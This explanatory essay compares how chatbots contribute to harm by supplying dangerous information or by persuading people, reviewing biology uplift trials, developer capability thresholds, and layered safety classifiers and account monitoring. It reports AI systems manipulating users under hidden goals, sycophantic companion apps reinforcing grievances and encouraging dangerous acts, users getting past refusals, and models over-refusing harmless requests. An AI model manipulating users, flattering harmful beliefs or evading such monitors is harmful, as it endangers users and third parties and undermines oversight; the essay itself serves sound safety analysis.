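# Dangerous information and harmful persuasion: two risks of conversational AI compared

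## Two ways a conversation can lead to a harmful act

A dialogue system is an AI system that people converse with, such as a general chatbot or a companion app. It can contribute to a deliberate harmful act in two ways. It can give a person knowledge or skill that the act requires (the information route), or change what the person believes, wants or decides to do (the persuasion route). Many people are exposed to both routes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day.

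Two invented conversations show the difference. Martin and Joel lose their jobs at the same warehouse. Martin has already decided to hurt his former manager and the people around her. He asks a chatbot which substances would make a poisonous gas, how much he would need and how to release it indoors. If the chatbot answers, he gains information he lacked, but his intention stays the same.

Joel wants company, so he talks to a companion app most evenings and tells it about his dismissal. The app agrees that the manager treated him badly, which may well be true. A week later it agrees that she did it on purpose. Over the following month it agrees that nobody else understands him, that a formal complaint would be pointless, and that a man with any self-respect would not let the matter rest. One night he drives to her house with a kitchen knife. He never asks the app for instructions and doesn't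 need any, because he owned the knife and knew the address before he installed the app.

### Capability and intent

A deliberate harmful act requires both intent and capability. Martin already had the intent, and the chatbot supplied the capability. Joel was already capable of acting when the app supplied the intent, or at least helped it grow. So information mainly raises capability and persuasion mainly raises intent, though each can also have the other's effect. Someone who learns that an attack is easier than he thought may start to want it, and someone whom a system keeps encouraging may persist through months of study that he would otherwise have given up.

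Defence analysts have long worked with the same split. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their adage that threat equals capability times intent to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on disarmament in the Cold War. Singer's version was:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Both factors are estimates, because a government has to judge its opponent's strength and plans from outside. They multiply, so a perceived threat disappears if either factor falls to zero. Singer was after the capability factor: he proposed that states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. As Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat in the end went away through the other factor, when the Soviet Union fell and the intent went with it. (Whether it went all the way to zero is another matter.)

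Singer wrote about states, and his formula is a rule of thumb even there. It leaves out opportunity and the target's defences, and a numerical estimate of the risk from dialogue systems needs a longer chain of probabilities. But the multiplication is still useful for individuals because it shows that the effect of a gain in one factor depends on the level of the other. A synthesis route for a nerve agent adds almost no danger if the chemist who has it would never use it. Persuading someone to want a nerve agent attack also achieves little while he has no idea how to make the agent. Very few people have the skill to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so information is often what is missing. By contrast, nearly every adult is already capable of attacking someone with a kitchen knife, and most refrain because they do not want to do it.

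Capability also has to be measured against what the person could have done with the tools they would otherwise use. Uplift is how much the model increases their chance of completing a task over that baseline. If Martin could have found the same recipe with a search engine in ten minutes, the chatbot gave him little uplift, however alarming its answer looks.

That argument has a weak spot, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified well before chatbots of this kind existed. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts such hazards partly by the form in which the information travels:

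- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard needs no specifics. The bare idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a developer with the right preparation, who can work out the rest.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent option, even if everything about it is already public.

The attention hazard is the one relevant to search engines. There are countless ways to do harm, so narrowing the options helps someone who intends it. A chatbot that withholds quantities from Martin but tells him which of ten candidate substances is the most promising has still saved him work. The defence that the information is already on the internet is therefore incomplete. How incomplete is an empirical question, and Bostrom says explicitly that he is cataloguing the hazards, not measuring them.

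Bostrom's catalogue also includes something close to the persuasion route. In an ideological hazard, an idea combines with a person's other ideas to cause harm that nobody intends. His example is a man who believes that a certain scripture is literally true and will do whatever it commands, but has not yet read its line "Thou shalt drink sea water". Telling him about that line would harm him, even though the scripture does contain it. Bostrom contrasts this with the "instrumental" hazard of the idea of a nuclear bomb, but admits that this idea is also hazardous only when combined with other beliefs, about the physics and technology needed to build one.

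The two distinctions do not coincide, though. Bostrom considers only true information and excludes utterances that do harm as commands, such as a dictator's order to invade. Joel's app told him some false things and others that were hardly information at all, such as the remark about self-respect, so we need terms for influence to describe what happened to him.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

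The most careful attempt at one for AI is *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mainly at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. It divides influence into three forms. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as an imminent physical threat. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

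The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and defines each as a property of a system's outputs. Both kinds of output are likely to lead users to form, strengthen or change a behaviour, belief or preference. Rationally persuasive output does this by giving users relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is also likely to damage users' autonomy in thinking or the quality of their decision-making.

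Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Plenty of manipulation involves no deception, as when a system plays on someone's guilt without causing them to believe anything untrue. El-Sayed and colleagues also adopt the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between manipulation that bypasses reason and manipulation that counters it. Manipulation bypasses reason when the person does not notice the attempt. It counters reason when it stirs up a desire or emotion that the person is aware of but that runs against their considered judgement. Joel experienced both, since the slow accumulation of agreement bypassed his reasoning and the appeal to his self-respect countered it. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself, because emotions often carry information that a sensible decision should take into account.

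The 2024 definitions depend only on what an output is likely to do to the person who reads it, not on what the system intends. Accounts of manipulation between humans usually require intent, and many also require that the manipulation be covert. Leaving intent out is convenient because there is no settled way to decide whether a language model intends anything. A later paper from an overlapping group, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), is less consistent. It describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason, but measures it without establishing intent, by counting tactics such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises in a model's replies.

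Other boundaries of manipulation are disputed too. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish it from nudging, which influences people through how choices are arranged, but the 2024 paper had listed default options, anchoring and decoys among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. Whether manipulation must be covert is also disputed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation only as "often" covert, and some philosophers hold that a person can manipulate someone openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the line between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for the health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. Real conversations are mixed like this, which makes it hard to label a whole conversation as either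 manipulation or legitimate influence.

The distinction between process harm and outcome harm is less open to dispute and more useful for comparing risks. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy or capacity to reason, whatever happens afterwards. Many philosophers regard manipulation as wrong for this reason alone, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Outcome harm is any bad result of the changed belief or action. Manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when a system gives someone good reasons to adopt a healthier diet and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder.

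Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call propensity, as a proxy for process harm. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measure how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to the model, which they call efficacy.

The woman Joel goes to attack is no safer if the reasons that persuaded him were relevant and accurately stated. The persuasion route therefore includes more than manipulation, and a safeguard that caught every manipulative sentence would still let through a calm, well-sourced case for violence.

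### Where the persuasive pressure comes from

Pressure on a user can start with an operator, the person or firm that deploys the system and writes its standing instructions. A fraudster may set up a chatbot to talk people out of their savings, and a political group may use one to spread extremist views. A model can also manipulate users when the operator hasn't asked it to. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of moving participants for or against a public policy. When the model was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation, 8.8% did. A language model did the counting, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Both conditions are examples of pressure that starts with the operator, because the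 model was instructed to persuade in each. The experiment gives no rate for a model with no such goal.

Pressure can also start with the model, without anyone asking for it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the long-term dangers of persuasive systems, argues that because customers reward replies that please them, systems trained on their feedback tend to tell people what they want to hear and harden the beliefs they already have. The essay gives no experimental evidence for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that several studies have found harm in products that developers optimised for engagement, including some companion apps. The harms were psychological dependence, reinforcement of harmful beliefs and encouragement of dangerous acts.

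The remaining source is the user. Here the system repeats what the user already thinks with more confidence, without adding an aim or belief of its own. This comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and validate them when it should not. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an assistant that learns that a user does not think humans cause climate change, and then shows him less and less that would contradict him. Joel's case is mostly of this type, since he had the grievance before the app repeated it. This type is hard to distinguish from pressure from the model, because the same training can produce both. The best test is probably where the harmful idea first appeared. If the app had been the first to suggest that the manager acted on purpose, that step would have come from the model.

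*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts AI risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. It defines misuse as humans intentionally deploying a system to cause harm, misalignment as a system pursuing goals that differ from what people intended, and systemic risk as harm that emerges from complex interactions no single actor planned. The fraudster's chatbot fits this definition of misuse. A health service that instructs a model to persuade people to exercise is not misusing it, even if somebody gets hurt. A firm that tunes a companion app for engagement, knowing that a few users come to harm, is harder to place. The definition leaves it out because harm is not the firm's aim, though one may well blame the firm for carelessness.

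Pressure that starts with the model is closest to misalignment and is not misuse. Amplifying a user's own beliefs is usually not misuse either, because the user came to talk and not to cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats risks from human-AI interaction as a blend of misalignment and systemic risk. Amplification is misuse, however, when a user who has already decided on an attack asks the model to argue away his last doubts, because he is in effect acting as his own operator.

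This matters for anyone who monitors such systems. Martin's request is misuse, and a classifier, a program that reads and labels messages, can look for evidence of it in his own words. Joel's messages contain no request for a weapon, and for most of the month he has no harmful purpose that a program could find.

Whether persuasion is harder to monitor than dangerous information depends on how much uplift a model gives to people who already mean harm, and how far it can sway people who do not, with and without instructions to persuade. It also depends on what a classifier can detect in a conversation and on the base rate, the share of all conversations or users in which the target is present. When the target is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. A developer's safety framework may also set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for extra safeguards, and someone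 has to decide whether a model's power to persuade deserves one as much as its knowledge of pathogens does.

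## How dangerous information turns into harm, and how the added risk is measured

For Martin's question to the chatbot to end with people breathing the gas, the chatbot has to answer, and the answer has to be correct and complete enough to work from. Martin then has to get what the instructions call for, follow them himself and go through with the attack. If any of these steps fails, the harm does not happen, or at least not in this way.

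### From a question to an act

Most people who ask about poisons do not want to hurt anyone. They include students, novelists and parents whose child has just drunk something from under the sink. Martin is a rare exception, and the rest of the chain matters only for people like him.

Next, he has to get past the model's refusal. Developers train models to turn down such requests and run filters that block dangerous answers, but it is unclear how much this hinders a person who persists. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biology training a range of commercial models and a set of hard questions relevant to biological weapons. Of the participants with access to the models, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure needs some caution because it comes from an automated reading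 of what participants wrote, which counts anyone who never mentioned an obstacle as having met none. Many of the questions also came from standard biology tests for AI models, and a model may have no reason to refuse those questions.

Models can also give wrong answers. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), they frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. An expert can often catch such mistakes, but a novice may not recognise them or know which follow-up question would expose them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may hinder a determined user more than a refusal would, because he will recognise a refusal and look elsewhere.

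Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising and struggle to put it into words, so even a perfect text answer may not convey it. Hong and colleagues give the examples of keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Their participants, including those with chatbots, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show techniques that text can only describe.

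An attacker then needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. A chatbot can list what he needs, but it cannot make a supplier sell it to him or keep the neighbours from noticing. Uplift studies provide little evidence about this step, and Hong and colleagues left it out by providing a fully equipped laboratory. Even after getting everything he needs, the attacker may lose his nerve, injure himself, attract the attention of the police or find that what he made does not work.

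For a person who already has the intent, the chain can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(workable instructions) × P(able to follow them) × P(gets the materials) × P(carries out the act)

Each probability assumes that the person has completed the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 30%, 20%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 0.6%. A chatbot that raises the chance of getting workable instructions from 30% to 90% raises the product to 1.8%. The risk triples, but the difficult later steps limit the increase to 1.2 percentage points. If workable instructions had already been easy to find, say with a 90% chance, a flawless chatbot could have raised the risk by at most a ninth. How much risk a model adds therefore depends on whether it helps with a step that was holding people back.

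### Why the comparison is with search engines and books

This is why researchers measure uplift instead of just counting dangerous answers. An uplift trial gives two groups the same task, one with the model and one without, and lets both use the tools they would have had anyway, usually the internet. If researchers assign people to the groups at random and the groups' success differs by more than chance would explain, the difference is probably due to the model.

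Researchers report the difference between the groups in several ways that are easy to confuse. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the model group succeed, the difference is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

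Developers have run few such trials. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of the company's model Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial like this can show whether a model helps people write a better plan, though in groups this small one or two unusually able people could shift the result. It provides little evidence of whether anyone could carry the plan out.

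Because the control group has access to the internet, an experiment can also test the argument that "it's all public anyway". If that argument were right, people with a chatbot would do no better than people with a search engine. There are good reasons to expect that they will sometimes do better.

A chatbot can add risk through selection, the source of Bostrom's attention hazard, by picking the right paper out of thousands. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this. On seven of their eight sets of tasks, novices with models beat novices without. On the eighth, a long virology design problem, the two groups scored about the same (0.534 with models and 0.582 without). For that problem, the researchers had given every participant the key published paper, which they think removed the search and left only the reading. If they are right, much of the models' help on the other tasks came from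 finding and sorting material that was already public. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions on the virology task and some models refused to help.

Unlike a book, a chatbot can also correct a user's mistakes. In the same study, access to models led to a 37-percentage-point increase in the share of responses that showed a major error being corrected, although the 95% confidence interval is very wide (5.6 to 66.5). Yet only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help. They were more likely to name explaining concepts or finding information, so asking people what helped them may be a poor way to learn how uplift works.

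Finally, a chatbot fits its answer to the person's situation. Someone whose attempt has failed can describe what he did and ask what to try next, where a search engine would return a general guide. Hong and colleagues set out to measure how much this helps a person working in a laboratory.

### A randomised trial in a working laboratory

From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, half studied or worked in biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help with those filters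 off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

The participants worked on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. The other two were accurate pipetting, which came first, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

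The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models lowering the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the results are not conclusive. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

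Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing how the trial had gone, so it deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand.

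The 1.4 applies to a single task. It can't simply be compounded over several, because people who are good at one task are likely to be good at the next. Treating three tasks as independent would give nearly 2.9. The researchers' own estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

The results for partial progress were more consistent. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded than of the group without. The models seem to have helped most at the start, for example with working out an approach and requesting materials, and less at the end. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

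The trial does show that ordinary novices with mid-2025 chatbots did not become competent virologists in eight weeks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, and specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates in both groups were far lower. This is direct evidence about the hands-on step, which text-based tests miss.

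The trial cannot show that models give no uplift. With so few completions, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. It also did not cover the whole chain. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, some in simplified form. A real attempt would be harder in these respects. It might be easier in others, since a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, study at home (which the trial forbade) and ask other people for help. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

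### The same kind of help at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found much larger gains. They tested novices on problems that can be solved entirely at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without models.

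The study's headline is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, however, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a factor of three and a half. That is still a big effect. Average scores on four of the task sets, where 1 is a perfect score, show how uneven it was:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
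|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| ABC-Bench (Fragment), a coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | none given |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | none given |

Novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. This shows that a novice with a model can produce a good answer to a virologist's question, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so it doesn't show that the novice knows more virology than a virologist.

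The models helped a lot at the computer but little in the laboratory, and differences between the models don't explain the gap. Both studies used much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both control groups had the internet. The choice of statistic explains only a little of the gap. Even for growing cells, the laboratory task where the models helped most clearly, the odds ratio is about 1.8.

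The most likely reason is that the computer study required only correct answers, so a participant could score full marks by copying the model's output without understanding it. Many would have done better to copy more, because models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. In the laboratory, someone with a correct answer still has to do the physical work, and a wrong answer may waste days.

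The participants in the two studies also differed. Some of Zhang and colleagues' recruits had experience in testing language models and writing prompts for them, while participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training and whatever they learned during the trial. Laboratory participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone did not make up for inexperience. The studies also have different weaknesses. Few people succeeded in the laboratory trial, although it had many participants. The computer study collected many answers, but only ten people answered its written questions, and they may not resemble novices in general.

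Mid-2025 models greatly raised the chance of getting good instructions, and raised the chance of carrying them out by a modest and uncertain amount. People who already have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge might gain more than the novices in either study, though neither study tested such people.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers cannot wait for an eight-week trial each time they release a model, so they have to decide on weaker evidence. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent,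 which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos 5.1 had received the same rating three weeks earlier, and Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July.

The case for keeping Opus 5.5 below CB-2 rested largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found only modest differences between the two across its tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. The judgement is therefore only about as reliable as the one on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said it held "with some uncertainty". That earlier assessment combined human-run evaluations with automated tests, including one on designing RNA sequences. In an outside review, MCNAIR points out that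 the assessment depends on evaluations that need intensive human work. These can detect failures of judgement that an automated test would miss, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

There is little independent confirmation of the weapons judgement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, but its work does not bear on that judgement. METR examined how far the model might speed up AI research, and states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

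The CB-1 rating and the laboratory trial concern similar people. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, and the participants Hong and colleagues recruited had much the same background. The models in the trial did not raise their completion rate, but the difference between that result and the rating may partly reflect the age of the models, since Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of them. The standards also differ. A model can meaningfully help a person who still fails, and participants with chatbots did get further through the steps without finishing more often. Anthropic also says it will "treat" the model as having these capabilities, which commits the company to safeguards without claiming that anyone has shown a novice making a weapon. That seems sensible when the evidence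 is this incomplete, as long as nobody cites the rating as a measurement of uplift.

The same notes define CB-1 more broadly than the system card does, as help to create or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. The trials leave out two steps, obtaining materials and deploying a weapon.

### What happened when a book supplied the method

None of these studies measured actual deaths, but a 1993 study did. In 1991, a best-selling American book recommended methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. Its publication was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare what happened before and after. For the 1993 study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues examined suicides in New York City in the year after the book came out.

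Deaths by one of the recommended methods increased substantially, but neither the number of suicides by other methods nor the overall suicide rate changed significantly. So the book probably affected what some people did, but the study provides no clear evidence that more people died. One would expect this pattern if the book mainly changed the method used by people who would otherwise have died another way.

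It does not prove that, because a rise can be real without being statistically significant. Ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide a small rise in the total, especially in a single city. A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found that between 1990 and 1991, U.S. deaths rose from 334 to 437 for one recommended method and from 3,143 to 3,314 for another, an increase of 274 in all. It found no change in the other methods. These results look more like additional deaths than substitution. But a fall of 274 spread over every other method might well go unnoticed, and the number of deaths could have risen for reasons unrelated to the book. Settling the question would require knowing what the book's readers would have done without it.

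The book also recommended the methods it described, so it may have influenced some readers' intentions as well as informing them. Counts of deaths cannot separate these two effects.

The harm a chatbot adds by giving people information about a method depends on what they would have done without it. A rise in the method's use shows only that the information reached people and that they acted on it. If they have other means within reach, the information may mostly change which method they use. It is likely to add more harm when someone wants to kill hundreds of people and has few alternatives. Substitution can also make things worse. If the chatbot had led Martin to release a gas instead of using a knife as he had planned, the number of attacks would be the same, but there might be more victims.

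## Detecting dangerous information in conversations

The chatbot's developer can try to withhold a recipe for poisonous gas even though it is hard to know whether the recipe would change what Martin does. Trying to withhold it only requires a program that can recognise it.

Such a program has a fairly clear target because the developer can describe the forbidden content in advance. Anthropic writes a "constitution" for its classifiers, a set of plain-language rules about what its models may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The company trains the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from these rules.

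OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, sorts biological content in a similar way:

- Biological weaponisation is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology is any help of practical value in designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
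- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not enable anyone to do the laboratory work.

The forbidden content also has to appear in the text, where a classifier can read it, because Martin can't use quantities he never sees. An expert can judge the answer without knowing anything about Martin, because a correct synthesis route is correct for any reader. OpenAI had biologists label test examples by hand. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) automated the judging. Language models wrote a checklist for each dangerous question, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. Such a checklist would be hard to write for Joel's app, whose remarks did harm largely because of who was reading them.

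### From the model's refusal to the user's account

Suppose Martin puts his question to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards that would apply to Martin's question.

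The first safeguard is the model's own training. A simple way to train refusals is to have the model judge the user's intent and then either help or decline. This works poorly for biology, because the same question may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", which trains the model to focus on whether its answer is safe and lets it give a general explanation without the actionable details.

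On OpenAI's test prompts, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, double Sol's 1.1%, though OpenAI calls this a slight regression. Results also depend heavily on how hard the user tries. On high-risk biology prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier versions, Sol refused only 5.8%, while Astra refused 97.3%. The test was biased against Sol, but it shows why OpenAI does not rely on training alone.

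A fast classifier that uses little compute also checks whether the conversation concerns biology or chemistry, without judging whether it is dangerous. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI set this classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. In testing, it caught 96.0% of that content (its recall), and 73.7% of the content it flagged was about biology (its precision). The false flags do little harm because a flag only sends the exchange on for closer reading. Astra has more than one topic classifier, and a flag from any of them triggers that closer reading, which makes misses less likely but unnecessary checks more common.

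A slower model then reads the answer more closely, decides where it falls in OpenAI's list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. This monitor is stricter than the model's own training and may block help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. In the ChatGPT agent tests, the equivalent monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI chose difficult examples, including attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so recall is probably higher on more typical requests. The precision figure doesn't apply to real use, because it depends on how many of the test examples were dangerous.

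SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. These results are less favourable than OpenAI's own. The two organisations may disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio noted when it tested Sol that the answers its test counts as non-refusals vary in risk.

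The remaining safeguard applies to accounts. If an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, first with automated tools and in some cases by hand. It can then apply stricter filters, restrict the account's access to biological capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. For ChatGPT agent, the reviewers included experts in biological threats, and OpenAI said it might notify the police in extreme cases. A ban does not stop the person from acting. For example, OpenAI had flagged and closed the attacker's account before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

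Reviewing accounts gives a provider more chances to catch dangerous use than judging single answers does. OpenAI's analysis suggests that someone making a biological weapon would have to use the model repeatedly over weeks or months. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each of ten dangerous conversations, and its misses are independent, it has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of catching at least one. In practice the chance would be lower, because a request that the monitor misses once is likely to get past it again.

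### What the monitoring costs

Each check uses computing power and blocks some answers it should allow. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of the company's classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or only about 19 more refusals.

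The newer design starts with a linear probe, a formula applied to numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the basic calculation is:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

*a* stands for the model's internal activations, and *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens in training, so that a single odd word would not make a whole answer look dangerous.

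If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, built from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the question and answer together. The system then combines their scores, before the conversion to probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the separate classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did.

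Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others:

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
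|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The testers counted a method as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found too few serious weaknesses in the three newer systems to rank them against each other, but as a group these systems held up better than the older design.

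The table also qualifies Anthropic's claim that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final design's clear advantage is that it costs far less to run.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% may be much higher than the share of conversations that are dangerous. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. I invented the base rate, but these error rates are realistic, because the best probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested missed about 1.4% of attacks when set to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

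Out of ten million conversations, 100 are dangerous and 9,999,900 are harmless. The classifier flags 99 of the dangerous ones and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so just under 1% of its alarms are real. As a formula:

P(dangerous, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

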